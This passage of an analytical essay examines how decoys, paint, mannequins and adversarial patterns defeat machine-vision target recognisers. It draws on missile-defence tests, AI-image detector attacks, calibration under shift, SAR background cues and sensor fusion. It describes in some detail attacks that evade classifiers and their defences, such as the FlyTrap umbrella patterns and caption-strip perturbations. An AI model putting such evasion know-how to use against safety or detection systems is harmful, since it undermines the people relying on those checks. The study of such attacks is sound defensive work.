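| Truck with drainpipe | 300 | 3 | 1% |
| Plywood launcher | 50 | 20 | 40% |
| All together | 650 | 23 | 3.5% |

The 3.5% depends on how many decoys of each kind the testers made. Adding 1,000 more painted trucks would lower it to 1.4% without any change to the recogniser. The 3.5% would match the real danger only if the crew chose its decoys in the same proportions as the testers, but a crew that knows about the plywood has no reason to build anything else. The 40% is also uncertain, because with 50 trials the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 26% to 55%.

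Testers can report the worst species of decoy only from among those they tried. Testers of fingerprint readers keep adding new materials for this reason, but a criminal can still use a recipe they haven't tested.

### Missile-defence tests and the choice of decoys

Tests of the US Ground-based Midcourse Defense system show what can happen when the people who run a test also choose its decoys. The system is meant to destroy nuclear warheads in space by hitting them with a small homing craft called a kill vehicle. An attacker can release balloons along with the warhead, and because there is no air to slow them, the light balloons travel exactly like the heavy warhead. The kill vehicle's infrared sensors detect every object as a point of light until a second or two before impact, so its software compares the brightness and flicker of each point with stored descriptions of what to expect. Because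 the software relies on stored descriptions, these tests don't provide direct evidence about learned classifiers, but anyone testing a classifier has to choose decoys too.

In *Decoys Used in Missile Defense Intercept Tests, 1999-2018*, Wright (2019) reviewed all 18 intercept tests from that period for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that has long criticised the missile defence programme. He found that the decoys looked very different from the warhead and that the kill vehicle had advance descriptions of each object.

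| Object released with the warhead | First intercept test | Brightness compared with the warhead |
|---|---|---|
| Balloon, 2.2 m wide | 1999 | About 6 times |
| Last stage of the rocket | 1999 | About 3 times |
| Balloon, 1.7 m wide | 2001 | More than 3 times (estimated) |
| Two balloons, 0.6 m wide | 2002 | One third to one half |

In 1997 and 1998, before these tests, kill vehicles flew past a group of objects without trying to hit anything, and they could not distinguish some of the objects from the warhead. According to Wright, later tests left those objects out, which is like deleting the plywood row from the spoof tester's table.

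In a test in 2000, the decoy balloon failed to inflate properly. The general in charge of the programme said on camera that this "presents a problem for the system that we didn't expect". The kill vehicle then failed to separate from its rocket, so nobody learned how serious the problem was.

Going by Wright's descriptions, a working kill vehicle met properly deployed decoys in only seven of the 18 tests. In the other 11, there were no decoys, or the balloons or the interceptor failed. Even if the kill vehicle picked out the warhead all seven times, the formula for a record with no failures gives an upper bound of 35% on its failure rate, and that bound applies only to the easy kind of decoy.

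Other evidence supports Wright, though not all of it is independent. The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025) counts 11 hits in 20 intercept tests and reports that no test up to 2021 included complex countermeasures. However, its account of the decoys cites Wright, and one of its co-chairs also works for the Union of Concerned Scientists. JASON, a panel of scientists who advise the US government, provides a better check. In the released summary of its classified report, quoted in Aftergood's *JASON on BMD Midcourse Discrimination (2010)* (2016), JASON credited the Missile Defense Agency with a good record of interceptions, but under conditions that often didn't challenge the system's ability to pick out the warhead. It recommended that an independent agency run a test programme for countermeasures.

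The Missile Defense Agency's *Test and Targets* page, by contrast, describes the targets and countermeasures as "threat-representative" and says that each test adds harder objectives and becomes more realistic. The agency uses ground tests and simulations for threats that it can't afford to reproduce in flight, which is reasonable when a flight test costs $200 million to $300 million by the American Physical Society's estimate. But a simulated decoy is only as realistic as the model used to create it. The Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, finds in its fiscal 2025 review, *Missile Defense System (MDS)*, that flight tests, ground tests and simulations have all been limited in the variety of realistic countermeasures. The office says the system has demonstrated that it can stop a small number of missiles that carry "simple countermeasures".

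The agency also says that one benefit of testing is that it sends other countries a credible message about US defences. It is hard to use the same test to impress an enemy and to look for weaknesses, because testers who want to impress have a reason to choose decoys they can beat over the ones they can't.

*Countermeasures, Penetration Aids, and Missile Defense*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, argues that the critics may have overrated decoys. Most of the literature still relies on an assessment from 2000 that the Union of Concerned Scientists co-published, but US-built defences have since intercepted, in Ukraine, Russian missiles equipped with countermeasures. CSIS thinks these interceptions are a reason to re-examine the question.

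Decoy builders also struggle to test their decoys, because they need to know how the other side's sensors work. The US Navy spent nearly three years on countermeasures for its Polaris missile, but the decoys were too small for the low-frequency Soviet radars to see, and the jammers worked on the wrong frequencies. In a Soviet trial in 1961, radar operators could tell the inflatable decoys from the real target. Even a decoy that works can stop working after the other side updates its software without the builders finding out.

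This is a good argument against assuming that any country can easily build a convincing decoy, but it doesn't show that the midcourse system could cope with one. The interceptions in Ukraine involved Patriot, which engages shorter-range missiles inside the atmosphere, where air resistance soon separates a balloon from a warhead. DOT&E also says it has no access to the Army's data on how well Patriot has performed, so outsiders can't yet treat the combat record as a test.

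### Fake pictures under realistic conditions

A decoy maker who has a copy of the classifier and works with digital pictures can avoid the Polaris problem by checking the score after every change. In *The Deployment Gap in AI Media Detection*, Budhkar, Dhara and Sheth (2026) tested programs that distinguish photographs from AI-generated pictures. A fake that passes as a photograph is a decoy for the class "real".

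They made 1,000 fakes with the image generator Stable Diffusion, took real photographs from a standard collection, and trained two detectors, which both separated real from fake almost perfectly. Unlike the usual attack, theirs may change pixels only in a strip at the top or bottom of the picture, where people often add captions. The strip covers 22% of the picture's height, and no pixel may change by more than 16 brightness levels. The attack also has to keep working after somebody posts the picture online. At each step, it therefore resizes, compresses or otherwise degrades the picture at random and averages the gradient over the results, a method Athalye and colleagues used against random defences.

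An attack raised the share of fakes that one detector passed as real from 0.010 to 0.356. The 95% intervals, 0 to 0.026 before the attack and 0.289 to 0.422 after it, don't overlap, so chance doesn't explain the rise. Their widths suggest that the test used roughly 200 fakes, of which about 2 passed before the attack and 71 after.

Budhkar and colleagues also report a larger rise in the share of fakes that pass as real, from 0.055 to 0.780, when the search designs a separate change for each picture. That figure needs some caution because they report an accuracy of 0.885 under the same attack, which is impossible if half of the test pictures are fakes and 78% of them pass as real. The 0.356 is consistent with the accuracy reported beside it. It is also close to the 0.345 they got by adding the same pattern to every fake, which takes less work for someone with many pictures to post.

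The strip at the bottom also worsened the detector's calibration, raising its expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.167 to 0.251. The added error was mostly overconfidence in wrong answers. An ECE of 0.167 was already poor for a detector that made so few mistakes, so its scores needed recalibrating even without the strip.

The experiment has no results for pictures that were resized and compressed but not attacked, so it can't show how much of the damage comes from ordinary posting. It also used only one image generator, and the search needed the detector's weights. Even so, an attack confined to a caption-sized strip multiplied the 0.010, the sort of figure that appears in product descriptions, by about 35.

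### What official guidance asks of testers

Official guidance is consistent with the research on the principles but leaves the details to the tester. NIST's taxonomy of adversarial machine learning sorts attacks by the attacker's goals, access and knowledge, and by the stage at which the attack happens. Testers can use these categories to write a threat model. NIST also advises them to evaluate defences against strong adaptive attacks, but it sets no pass mark, and following the guidance is voluntary.

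Article 15 of the EU's AI Act covers systems classed as high-risk, such as some used in hiring or medical devices. Providers must achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and state the accuracy in the instructions for use. Where appropriate, they must also take measures against inputs designed to make the system err. The article doesn't specify a failure rate, perturbation budget or number of trials, and the European Commission is to encourage others to develop benchmarks and measurement methods. The Act doesn't apply to systems used only for military purposes, so it doesn't cover the launcher recogniser.

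The US National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023) concluded that the Air Force can't simply apply its existing test procedures to AI. The committee declined to say how much testing is enough in general, since that depends on the urgency, the risks and how predictable the system has to be, but it expects users to judge an AI system against the performance of whatever they had before. For the launcher recogniser, that means giving the same decoys to an analyst who has no recogniser and counting how many the analyst accepts.

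## How reliability changes with the conditions of use

A recogniser can do well in a careful test and then fail when its users point a different sensor at the same kind of object. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reports an example that Major General Daniel Simpson, a US Air Force intelligence official, described in late 2021. An experimental Air Force program for recognising missiles performed well on data from a sensor that viewed a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle. When it received data from another sensor, which viewed several missiles from almost directly overhead, its accuracy dropped to "maybe about 25 percent", at a stated confidence of 90%. Simpson worried less about the errors than about the confidence attached to them, and he blamed the training data, not the algorithm.

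The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so his account doesn't show which change caused the failure. His figures are also round numbers, and the article doesn't give the number of test images. Still, if the average confidence was 0.90 and the accuracy 0.25, the expected calibration error (ECE) was at least 0.65. That is higher than the 0.606 Obadinma and colleagues reached by deliberately attacking every one of their photographs.

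The obvious remedy is more overhead pictures, but armies have few pictures of an opponent's missiles from any angle. Loss and Johnson (2019), in *Will Artificial Intelligence Imperil Nuclear Deterrence?*, point out that pictures of commercial trucks are abundant but labelled pictures of mobile launchers are scarce. A network trained on such a mixture can raise its accuracy by classifying doubtful vehicles as trucks, which makes it miss launchers. Developers could add warped copies of the launcher pictures, but Loss and Johnson expect this to cause more false alarms, because some trucks will look like the warped launchers. They argue this from general principles and don't measure it.

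### Calibration after the pictures change

Dataset shift is a difference between the data used to build a classifier and the data it receives in use. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) compared how well confidence scores hold up under such shift by distorting the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test pictures in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five strengths each. Temperature scaling gave a low ECE on mildly distorted pictures, but the ECE rose significantly as the distortion got stronger. If blur makes a network wrong more often but doesn't shrink the gaps between its logits enough to match, a temperature that suits clear pictures leaves the scores too high.

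Ensembles, which average the scores of several networks that start from different random weights, held up best in these tests. The networks may agree on a familiar picture and disagree on a strange one, which lowers the confidence of the average. Five networks provided most of the benefit. Doubling the number of filters in a single network didn't help, so the gain didn't come from size alone.

Software distortions are a convenient substitute for real changes, but results on them may not hold for real changes. In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) trained 420 models on eight tasks with real shifts, such as a new X-ray scanner or a different country. Ensembles again improved calibration, as did starting from a large pretrained model instead of random weights.

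They also improved calibration under shift by adding photographs of textures, about a tenth as many as the ordinary pictures, to the data used to fit the temperature. This helped even with medical scans, which look nothing like textures. A likely reason is that networks are overconfident on the textures, so the fit lowers all the scores, and under shift most scores were too high. That would also explain why calibration on ordinary pictures got worse on several tasks. With ensembles, the textures often did more harm than good.

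In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) ran a test closer to the launcher case. They trained a small classifier on top of each of 16 image encoders (networks that turn a picture into a list of numbers) without changing the encoders. They then simulated cloud and other degradation in satellite and aerial pictures. The table gives the average ECE on the two data sets where every encoder received the same colour pictures.

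| Encoder's original training pictures | Clear pictures | Cloud (severity 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite and aerial images | 0.023 | 0.44 |
| Everyday photographs | 0.024 | 0.25 |

The encoders were equally well calibrated on clear pictures, so a buyer might reasonably prefer the ones built for satellite images. Under cloud, those were much more overconfident than the others. Their internal numbers changed less, although they lost just as much information about the scene. Under the heaviest cloud, average accuracy fell to 0.15, yet a confidence threshold still accepted nearly every picture. Temperature scaling and ensembles didn't correct the overconfidence. The ensembles probably did poorly because the encoder stayed fixed, which made their members' predictions too similar. This may explain the apparent conflict with Ovadia and colleagues' results. Another method roughly halved the ECE under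 severe cloud but tripled it on clear pictures.

*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) reports that classifiers that can abstain also became confidently wrong as the shift grew.

Developers can correct for some shifts, and *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) sets out the assumptions this requires. If the field has far more snow than the training data, for example, developers can give their few snowy pictures extra weight when they estimate errors or refit the scores. This works only if the training data contain some pictures like those in the field, and a given picture is as likely to show a launcher in the field as it was in training. The Air Force program apparently had no overhead pictures to reweight. Decoys violate the second assumption, because they make a picture of a tube on a truck bed less likely to show a launcher than it was in training.

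*Quantile Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Confidence Calibration* (2026) describes a newer recalibration method that relies on a weaker assumption. The method chooses the temperature for each answer from its rank among all the confidence scores, and the paper claims that it stays calibrated under most shifts if the ranking stays roughly the same. Cloud might leave the ranking roughly intact, but a decoy maker tries to move trucks from the bottom of the launcher ranking to the top.

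### Background clues in radar images

Synthetic aperture radar builds one image from echoes that a moving aircraft receives at many positions. Goodwin and colleagues explain that an object's echoes vary with the viewing angle, the surroundings and the sensor's settings, and that this variation is hard to model and therefore hard to include in training data.

The usual test data come from MSTAR, a set of radar images of ten military vehicles that US defence agencies released in the late 1990s. Under its standard operating condition, researchers train a network on images taken at a depression angle of 17° (the radar looks down 17° below the horizontal) and test it on images taken at 15°. Under an extended operating condition, the test images differ more from the training images. The newer ATRNet-STAR collection covers 40 types of civilian vehicle, and its extended conditions change the scene,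 the depression angle, the direction of view, the radar band or the polarisation.

Networks now classify about 99% of the MSTAR images correctly under the standard condition. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, trained networks on the same images with the vehicle blanked out, and on images that showed little but the vehicle. The last column of the table shows the results when the ATRNet-STAR test images came from different scenes than the training images.

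| What the images showed | MSTAR, standard condition | ATRNet-STAR, same scenes | ATRNet-STAR, new scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 99.1% | 90.8% | 22.8% |
| Background only | 73.3% | 63.3% | 6.9% |
| Vehicle only | 98.5% | 87.3% | 30.8% |
| Random guessing | 10% | 2.5% | 2.5% |

Shaya obtained the 73.3% by blanking the central 96 by 96 pixels of each 128 by 128 image, leaving the network only a 16-pixel frame of ground. The images of each vehicle evidently share something in their surroundings, in both the training and test sets. Researchers have warned about this since 2004. *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR* (2023) explains that the standard condition can't expose the problem because a network that memorises the ground loses little accuracy when the test images have the same ground.

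Shaya's figures for background alone come from networks that were never shown a vehicle, so they measure how much information the ground carries, not how much of it an ordinary network uses. Shaya also recounts an experiment by Belloni and colleagues, who blanked the ground for a network trained on whole images. Its accuracy fell from 98% to 33%, nearly as far as when they blanked the vehicle. Part of that drop may be due to the blanking itself, which the network had never encountered. The new scenes give cleaner evidence, because networks trained on whole images did eight points worse there than networks trained on the vehicle alone, so what they had learned from the ground was misleading them.

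A model pretrained on about 180,000 radar images relied on the background even more than Shaya's main network did. It matched that network on whole MSTAR images but scored 5.9 points higher on the background alone.

If every launcher in the training pictures stood on a concrete pad, the classifier might mistake an ordinary truck parked on a pad for a launcher and miss a launcher in a wood, even with no decoys or netting.

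Shaya also measured the effect of the depression angle. With the number of training images held constant, accuracy averaged 57% when the nearest training angle was 15° away, 39% when it was 30° away and 26% when it was 45° away. Networks trained on one angle were 83% to 89% accurate at that angle. Spreading the same number of images over more angles didn't help.

In another experiment, 30 vehicle types had training images at the test angle and the other ten had only images taken 45° away. The network correctly classified 9.0% of the images of those ten types, compared with 22.4% when no type had training images at the test angle. It labelled 89.5% of their images as one of the other 30 types. Shaya suggests that the network had learned to associate the appearance of the test angle with the types it was trained on at that angle. A launcher recogniser could easily be trained on similarly uneven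 data, with images of trucks from every angle but of launchers from only one or two. Shaya calls the mistakes confident, but the experiment measured only which type the network chose, not its confidence scores.

Shaya proposes a rule that uses the picture's angle, which the operator knows, instead of the confidence score. The rule compares that angle with the nearest training angle for each candidate class and passes the picture to an analyst if the difference is large. The rule would probably have caught the Air Force failure, but it wouldn't catch a decoy photographed from a familiar angle.

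### When launchers are rarer than in the test

The imaginary recogniser flags 95% of launchers and 1% of trucks, and attaches 0.95 to every flag. Suppose these two rates stay the same in the field. The share of flags that are correct still depends on how many trucks there are for each launcher:

share of correct flags = 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.01 × trucks per launcher)

| Trucks per launcher | Share of flags that are launchers |
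|---|---|
| 5 (the test set) | 95% |
| 50 | 66% |
| 500 | 16% |
| 5,000 | 2% |

On a motorway with 500 trucks per launcher, a flag at 0.95 is right about 16% of the time. The recogniser is still 95 times as likely to flag a launcher as a truck (0.95 / 0.01), a figure called the likelihood ratio. On the test set, the odds that a vehicle is a launcher are 1 to 5 before looking at the picture, and a flag multiplies them by 95 to give 19 to 1, a probability of 0.95. On the motorway, the odds start at 1 to 500, so a flag raises them to only 0.19 to 1, a probability of 0.16.

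Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, give a correction that requires no retraining. Multiply each class's score by its new share of the inputs divided by its old share, then divide by the total so that the scores sum to 1 again:

new score of class k = (new share_k / old share_k) × score_k / (the same product added up over all classes)

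Launchers were 1/6 of the test set and are 1/501 of the vehicles on the motorway. Trucks have gone from 5/6 to 500/501.

- Launcher: (1/501) / (1/6) × 0.95 = 0.0114
- Truck: (500/501) / (5/6) × 0.05 = 0.0599
- New launcher score: 0.0114 / (0.0114 + 0.0599) = 0.16

In a two-class network, this means subtracting ln 100, or about 4.6, from the gap between the launcher and truck logits, because the odds of a launcher have fallen by a factor of 100. Platt scaling could make the same change through its offset b, but temperature scaling couldn't, because it never changes which class the network picks.

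After the correction, the recogniser labels every flagged vehicle a truck, but the flags still help an analyst decide which pictures to open. A flagged vehicle has a 16% chance of being a launcher, compared with about one in 10,000 for an unflagged one.

Operators often don't know the new shares. Saerens and colleagues estimate them from a batch of unlabelled pictures:

1. Start with the shares in the training data.
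2. Correct every score in the batch with the formula.
3. Average the corrected scores for each class, and use the averages as the new shares.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the shares stop changing.

If the recogniser flags vehicles on the motorway at exactly the expected rates, the estimated share of launchers falls from 16.7% to 2.1%, then 0.9%, and eventually settles at the true 0.2%. Saerens and colleagues tried the method on artificial data with a network trained on equal numbers of examples from two classes. When one class made up 10% of the test data, the method estimated its share at 14.7%, and the correction raised accuracy from 90.1% to 93.6%. Correcting with the true share would have given 94.0%.

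The method assumes that only the shares have changed and that the pictures within each class look as they did in training.

### When an adversary adds decoys

Now go back to five trucks per launcher, and suppose that the other side adds ten decoys for each real launcher. Each decoy has an even chance of getting flagged. For every launcher, the recogniser flags 0.95 launchers, 0.05 ordinary trucks and five decoys, so the share of correct flags is

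0.95 / (0.95 + 5 × 0.01 + 10 × 0.5) = 0.95 / 6.00 = 0.16

A flag is therefore as likely to be correct as on the motorway, but the correction for changed shares now gives the wrong result. One vehicle in 16 is a launcher, and the recogniser flags six in every 16. The estimation procedure can account for this many flags only with a higher share of launchers, so it estimates 39% when the true share is about 6%. The correction then raises the score of each flag from 0.95 to 0.98.

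Knowing the true share of launchers wouldn't fix the scores. With launchers entered as 1/16 of the vehicles, the formula gives each flag a score of 0.86, still far above 0.16. On the motorway, as in the test, the recogniser flagged 1% of everything that wasn't a launcher. With the decoys present, it flags 34%, and the likelihood ratio falls from 95 to 2.8. The formula can't correct for that drop because it only changes the odds that the ratio multiplies.

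An operator who wants the right answer needs to know the number of decoys multiplied by how often each one succeeds. The adversary influences both numbers.

| Decoys per launcher | Chance that each gets flagged | Share of flags that are launchers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 95% |
| 1 | 100% | 47.5% |
| 10 | 10% | 47.5% |
| 10 | 50% | 16% |
| 50 | 10% | 16% |
| 10 | 90% | 9.5% |

Fifty crude decoys produce as many false flags as ten good ones if each is a fifth as likely to fool the classifier. For most flags to be correct, the number of decoys per launcher multiplied by the fraction that fool the classifier has to stay below 0.9. Testers can estimate that fraction for decoys they built themselves, but the missile-defence tests showed that the result is a poor guide to how well someone else's decoys will work. An operator could also send people to inspect some flagged vehicles and count the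 launchers. This gives the share of flags that are correct on the day of the inspection, but the crew can build more decoys the next week.

*Class and subclass probability re-estimation to adapt a classifier* proposes a partial solution, which divides each class into subclasses and assumes that only their proportions change between training and use. If the training data contained trucks with drainpipes, the method could estimate a sudden increase in such trucks. It would still fail on a type of decoy that was missing from the training data.

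Hiding launchers has a different effect from using decoys. Suppose there are no decoys, but netting lowers the share of launchers that the recogniser flags from 95% to 50%. The flags are still 91% correct (0.50 / 0.55), but the share of launchers among the unflagged vehicles rises from 1% to 9%. An operator who checks only the flags would conclude that little had changed.

### Paint and mannequins in Ukraine

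The war in Ukraine has provided examples of both tactics in 2026 but hardly any measurements. Ukraine uses drones to hunt military trucks on roads in Russian-held territory, so the trucks are the real targets, like the launchers in the example.

The broadcaster RFE/RL reported on pictures of Russian military trucks painted with vivid zebra stripes, and later pictures showed a truck with a swirling black-and-white pattern. The purpose and effect of the paint are a matter of expert opinion. Geert De Cubber of Belgium's Military Academy told RFE/RL that patterns missing from a drone's training data would certainly affect its detector. Todd Humphreys of the University of Texas at Austin said that the paint makes the trucks look unlike the training images. Developers would need thousands of new pictures to retrain the classifier, he said, and the painters could then change the pattern. Neither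 expert reported a test. Unfamiliar inputs can also get high scores, as Hein and colleagues found with noise.

A spokesman for Brave1, a Ukrainian defence-technology initiative, said only that Russian forces keep testing new camouflage and that Ukraine keeps adapting. He also said that a human authorises every strike. If so, the paint may have to fool people too, and Humphreys thinks a person can easily see through it. It could still help the Russians if the software decides which vehicles to bring to an operator's attention. A Ukrainian weapon maker quoted by Air Force Times calls autonomous targeting effective in large offensives "where targets are not camouflaged", a more guarded claim than many advertisements would make.

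UNN's *Russians have begun placing soldier mannequins in the temporarily occupied territories* describes published photographs of pickup trucks carrying mannequins in uniforms and helmets beside mock machine guns, in imitation of the mobile teams that Russia uses to shoot down drones. A Ukrainian monitoring channel also reported mannequins in small shelters and dugouts along the roads. UNN, a Ukrainian news agency, took the story from The Moscow Times, which relied on Russian and Ukrainian monitoring channels. The article says that the mannequins are probably decoys meant to distract drones with machine vision, and that there are no reliable data on whether they work. Outsiders can't fill in the formula without the number of mannequins per real team and the number of drones that targeted the mannequins.

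Radar decoys have a longer record. An article in War on the Rocks by the founder of the decoy maker Fog Defence describes unarmed Russian drones fitted with a lens that gives them a radar signature close to an armed drone's. According to media reports, these decoys make up half of the swarms. At that share, if air defences treat every drone as armed, only half of their alarms are right. Each false alarm may use up an interceptor worth several hundred thousand dollars or more, while the decoy costs less than $10,000. The founder has a commercial interest in decoys but calls their effect on automated classifiers a hypothesis, because outsiders can't observe a classifier's decisions. A new decoy may work only until the other side retrains its classifier on confirmed examples.

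*To China's war planners, AI is just another thing to deceive*, in Defense One, describes an exercise in China in which one side spread decoy guns and fake unit signatures over a training range in the Gobi Desert. The other side, using AI-assisted targeting, fired on them and gave away its own positions. It had lost more than half of its firing units when the controllers stopped the exercise. The winning commander gave this explanation, and the article doesn't say how many decoys there were or what scores the targeting system gave them.

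## Evidence that is hard to fake, and what people do with a score

If there are ten decoys per launcher and each decoy has a 50% chance of being flagged, about 16% of the recogniser's flags are right. A flag's likelihood ratio is 95 for launchers against ordinary trucks, but only 0.95 / 0.50 = 1.9 for launchers against decoys. A flag is therefore strong evidence that a vehicle isn't an ordinary truck, but almost no evidence that it isn't a decoy.

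A high score justifies believing that an object is a launcher only if launchers get that score much more often than anything else the camera is likely to capture, including decoys, and launchers aren't too rare to begin with. When decoys are present, the operator needs a different kind of evidence, which launchers produce and decoys don't.

### Adding a second sensor

Suppose the operator adds a heat sensor that fires on 90% of launchers and on 10% of decoys and ordinary trucks. For every launcher on the road, the recogniser flags 0.95 launchers and 5.05 other vehicles, so the odds that a flagged vehicle is a launcher are 0.19 to 1. The heat sensor has a likelihood ratio of 0.9 / 0.1 = 9. If it also fires, the odds rise to 1.7 to 1, a probability of 63%. If it does not fire, the ratio is 0.1 / 0.9 and the probability falls from 16% to 2%. To get back to 95%, the operator would need a sensor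 with a ratio of about 100 instead of the heat sensor.

Multiplying the ratios is valid only if, for any one type of vehicle, the heat sensor's chance of firing doesn't depend on whether the recogniser was fooled. Well-made decoys can violate this condition even if nobody intends it. Suppose the 10% of decoys that set off the heat sensor all belong to the half that fool the recogniser, because the same careful crew built them. Then 20% of the flagged decoys set off the heat sensor, and the probability rises only to 46%. Testing each sensor separately would still give 50% and 10%, so testers have to try both sensors on the same decoys and count how often both are fooled.

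A crew that knows about the heat sensor can also put heaters in its decoys. In the table, heated decoys are assumed to set off the sensor as often as launchers do.

| Share of flagged decoys with heaters | Chance that a vehicle which triggers both sensors is a launcher |
|---|---|
| None | 63% |
| A quarter | 36% |
| Half | 25% |
| All | 16% |

If every decoy has a heater, a second sensor that detects heat adds nothing. Running a second photograph through the same recogniser also adds little, because a decoy that fooled it once will probably fool it again.

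### Attacks on combined sensors

Self-driving cars commonly combine a camera with LiDAR, which measures distances by timing laser pulses. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey of attacks on robots and vehicles, describes several attempts to defeat such combinations, including two evasion attacks. In 2021, Cao and colleagues 3D-printed objects that neither the camera nor the LiDAR picked up properly, and every combined detector they tested missed them. In 2024, Li and colleagues used a single object against camera, LiDAR and radar at once.

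In 2022, Hallyburton and colleagues fed false signals to the LiDAR but not the camera. They still compromised all eight perception programs they tried, some of which used both sensors. A combined system may therefore protect its user less than two separate sensors would, depending on how the software merges their data.

Khan and Hasan (2026), in *Cross-Modal Phantom*, studied decoys instead. They inserted a false object into the camera image and a matching cluster of false laser points at the same 3D position. In 400 driving scenes from a standard collection, this deceived a modern perception model 85.5% of the time. They simulated the effect on the sensor data and built none of the projectors or transmitters that a real attacker would need, so the result doesn't show how hard it is to fool both sensors consistently on a road.

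### A drone with only a camera

A device with one sensor can run many checks and still miss a simple deception. *FlyTrap* (Xie, Fakih and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack on drones that follow a person. These drones use a tracker rather than a classifier. The tracker stores a picture of the person, finds the best match in each new video frame, and draws a box around it with a confidence score.

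Most such drones infer how far away the person is only from the size of the box. A person looks half as tall at 12 metres as at 6, so if the box shrinks, the drone flies closer until the box is back to its original size. Xie and colleagues printed patterns on umbrellas that made the tracker draw its box around a small part of the umbrella instead of the whole person. If the box shrinks to half its height, a drone that was keeping 12 metres away flies in to 6 metres.

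They first tested this on a drone they had built, with full knowledge of its tracker. For safety, someone carried the drone towards the umbrella until the box regained its original size. They then flew three commercial drones, whose software they couldn't inspect, ten times each.

| Drone | Starting distance | Result over 10 flights |
|---|---|---|
| DJI Mini 4 Pro | 12 m | 6 came within 9 m (net-gun range), 3 within 6 m, none crashed |
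| DJI Neo | About 2 m | 6 crashed |
| HoverAir X1 | About 2 m | 8 crashed |

Only one of the umbrellas, with a pattern resembling a small standing person, worked on the commercial drones. A plain black umbrella had no effect in ten trials, so the pattern mattered, not just the covering. With only ten flights per drone, a rate of six in ten could reflect a true rate anywhere from about 26% to 88%.

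The confidence score gave no protection, because Xie and colleagues designed the pattern to raise the tracker's score for the wrong box. A drone that ignores low-confidence boxes would still follow that box. They also tested published defences that look for inconsistencies. One predicts from the last ten boxes what kind of object the tracker is following, and raises an alarm if it isn't a pedestrian. It caught 61% of the ordinary attacks but only 3% of those designed to evade it. Another compares the tracker's box with the output of separate programs that detect people and their poses. It raised an alarm in 52% of the attacks designed to evade it, less often than for a harmless umbrella (66%).

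Both defences use the same video as the tracker, so an umbrella can mislead all of them together. A laser rangefinder would measure the distance to the umbrella whatever was printed on it, and a drone could stop when the box implied 12 metres but the laser measured 7. Xie and colleagues did not test such a sensor, so this is an inference from how the attack works. Their drone carried a depth camera, but its controller steered using only the ordinary video. An attacker could also try to spoof a rangefinder, but a printed umbrella would not be enough to do it.

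### What it costs to fake a feature

How long a second sensor stays useful depends on how hard it is to fool. Signalling theory in economics deals with the general problem of telling two kinds of sender apart when both want to look like the better kind. A signal separates them if an impostor would lose more than it gains by imitating it, while the genuine sender still benefits from sending it.

Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, apply similar reasoning to classifiers. Their example is that the number of books in a home predicts how well a child does at school. If a school used this number for admissions, parents could buy an attic full of unread books. Hardt and colleagues model the problem as a game:

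1. A player called Jury publishes a classifier f, which outputs +1 (accept) or −1 (reject).
2. A player called Contestant has an input x and may change it to y at a cost c(x, y).
3. Contestant's payoff is f(y) − c(x, y), and Jury wants the answer to be right for the original x.

A rejected contestant gains 2 by going from −1 to +1, so it will change the input if some accepted input costs less than 2 to reach, and will otherwise leave it alone.

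Jury can respond by raising the threshold. Suppose Jury is a school, children from homes with more than 100 books do well, and each extra book costs 0.02, so a family will buy up to 99 books to qualify. If the school asks for 101 books, every family that already has at least two will qualify, and the number becomes useless. If it asks for 200, families with 101 or more will buy the rest, and families with 100 or fewer won't, so the school admits the right children. The drawback is that a family with 120 books has to buy 80 it doesn't want.

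The school needs to know what a book costs to arrive at 200 books. Hardt and colleagues found an efficient way to learn a nearly optimal classifier when each possible input has a price that doesn't depend on the starting point, as with books. They proved that for general costs, even getting close to the best classifier is computationally hard. They also reject secrecy as a robust solution, since information leaks and outsiders can often learn a classifier's rules from its decisions.

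In *Strategic Classification Made Practical* (2021), a classifier that ignored gaming was 81% accurate when nobody gamed it and about 54% accurate when people did, on data where guessing gives 50%. Training with correct assumptions about the gaming brought accuracy back to about 80% for all but the smallest values of one cost setting. The gaming was simulated with a known cost function, whereas a defender who faces real opponents has to guess their costs.

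The same comparison of cost and gain applies to the heaters. Suppose a vehicle that triggers both sensors draws a missile worth $50,000. A heater raises a decoy's chance of setting off the heat sensor from 10% to 90%, and the recogniser flags half of the decoys, so each heater wastes on average 0.5 × 0.8 × $50,000 = $20,000 of the operator's money. A crew that counts each dollar the operator loses as a dollar gained will fit any heater that costs less than this. The likelihood ratio of 9 then lasts only until the decoys have heaters. The comparison favours the decoy drones mentioned earlier even more, because they cost under $10,000 each. If an interceptor costs $300,000, the drones pay for themselves when one in 30 draws an interceptor.

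The best features are those that the real object can't work without and that a cheap copy can't have. Hardt and colleagues, who tested their method on spam reviews from a Brazilian social network, give the example of a link to a malicious website. The spammer could remove the link to look innocent, but the message would then no longer serve its purpose. For a missile launcher, the missile's weight might be such a feature, if a sensor could measure it.

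### Disguising the real thing

The school example assumes that good students want the school to recognise them. Launcher crews want to avoid being recognised, so they can make launchers look like decoys instead of making decoys look like launchers. The honest sender in signalling theory never uses this option.

Missile engineers call disguising a warhead as a decoy anti-simulation. *Countermeasures* (Sessler, Cornwall and colleagues, 2000), which CSIS says critics of missile defence still rely on, compares it with other ways to use decoys. An attacker could build replicas that match a warhead's shape, radar reflection, temperature and wobble, but the defence may find some small difference. The attacker could instead make every replica slightly different, so that the warhead doesn't stand out. With anti-simulation, the attacker hides the warhead in a metal-coated balloon, which radar can't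 penetrate, and releases it among many empty ones. The warhead's heat would warm its balloon, so the attacker puts small heaters in the empty ones.

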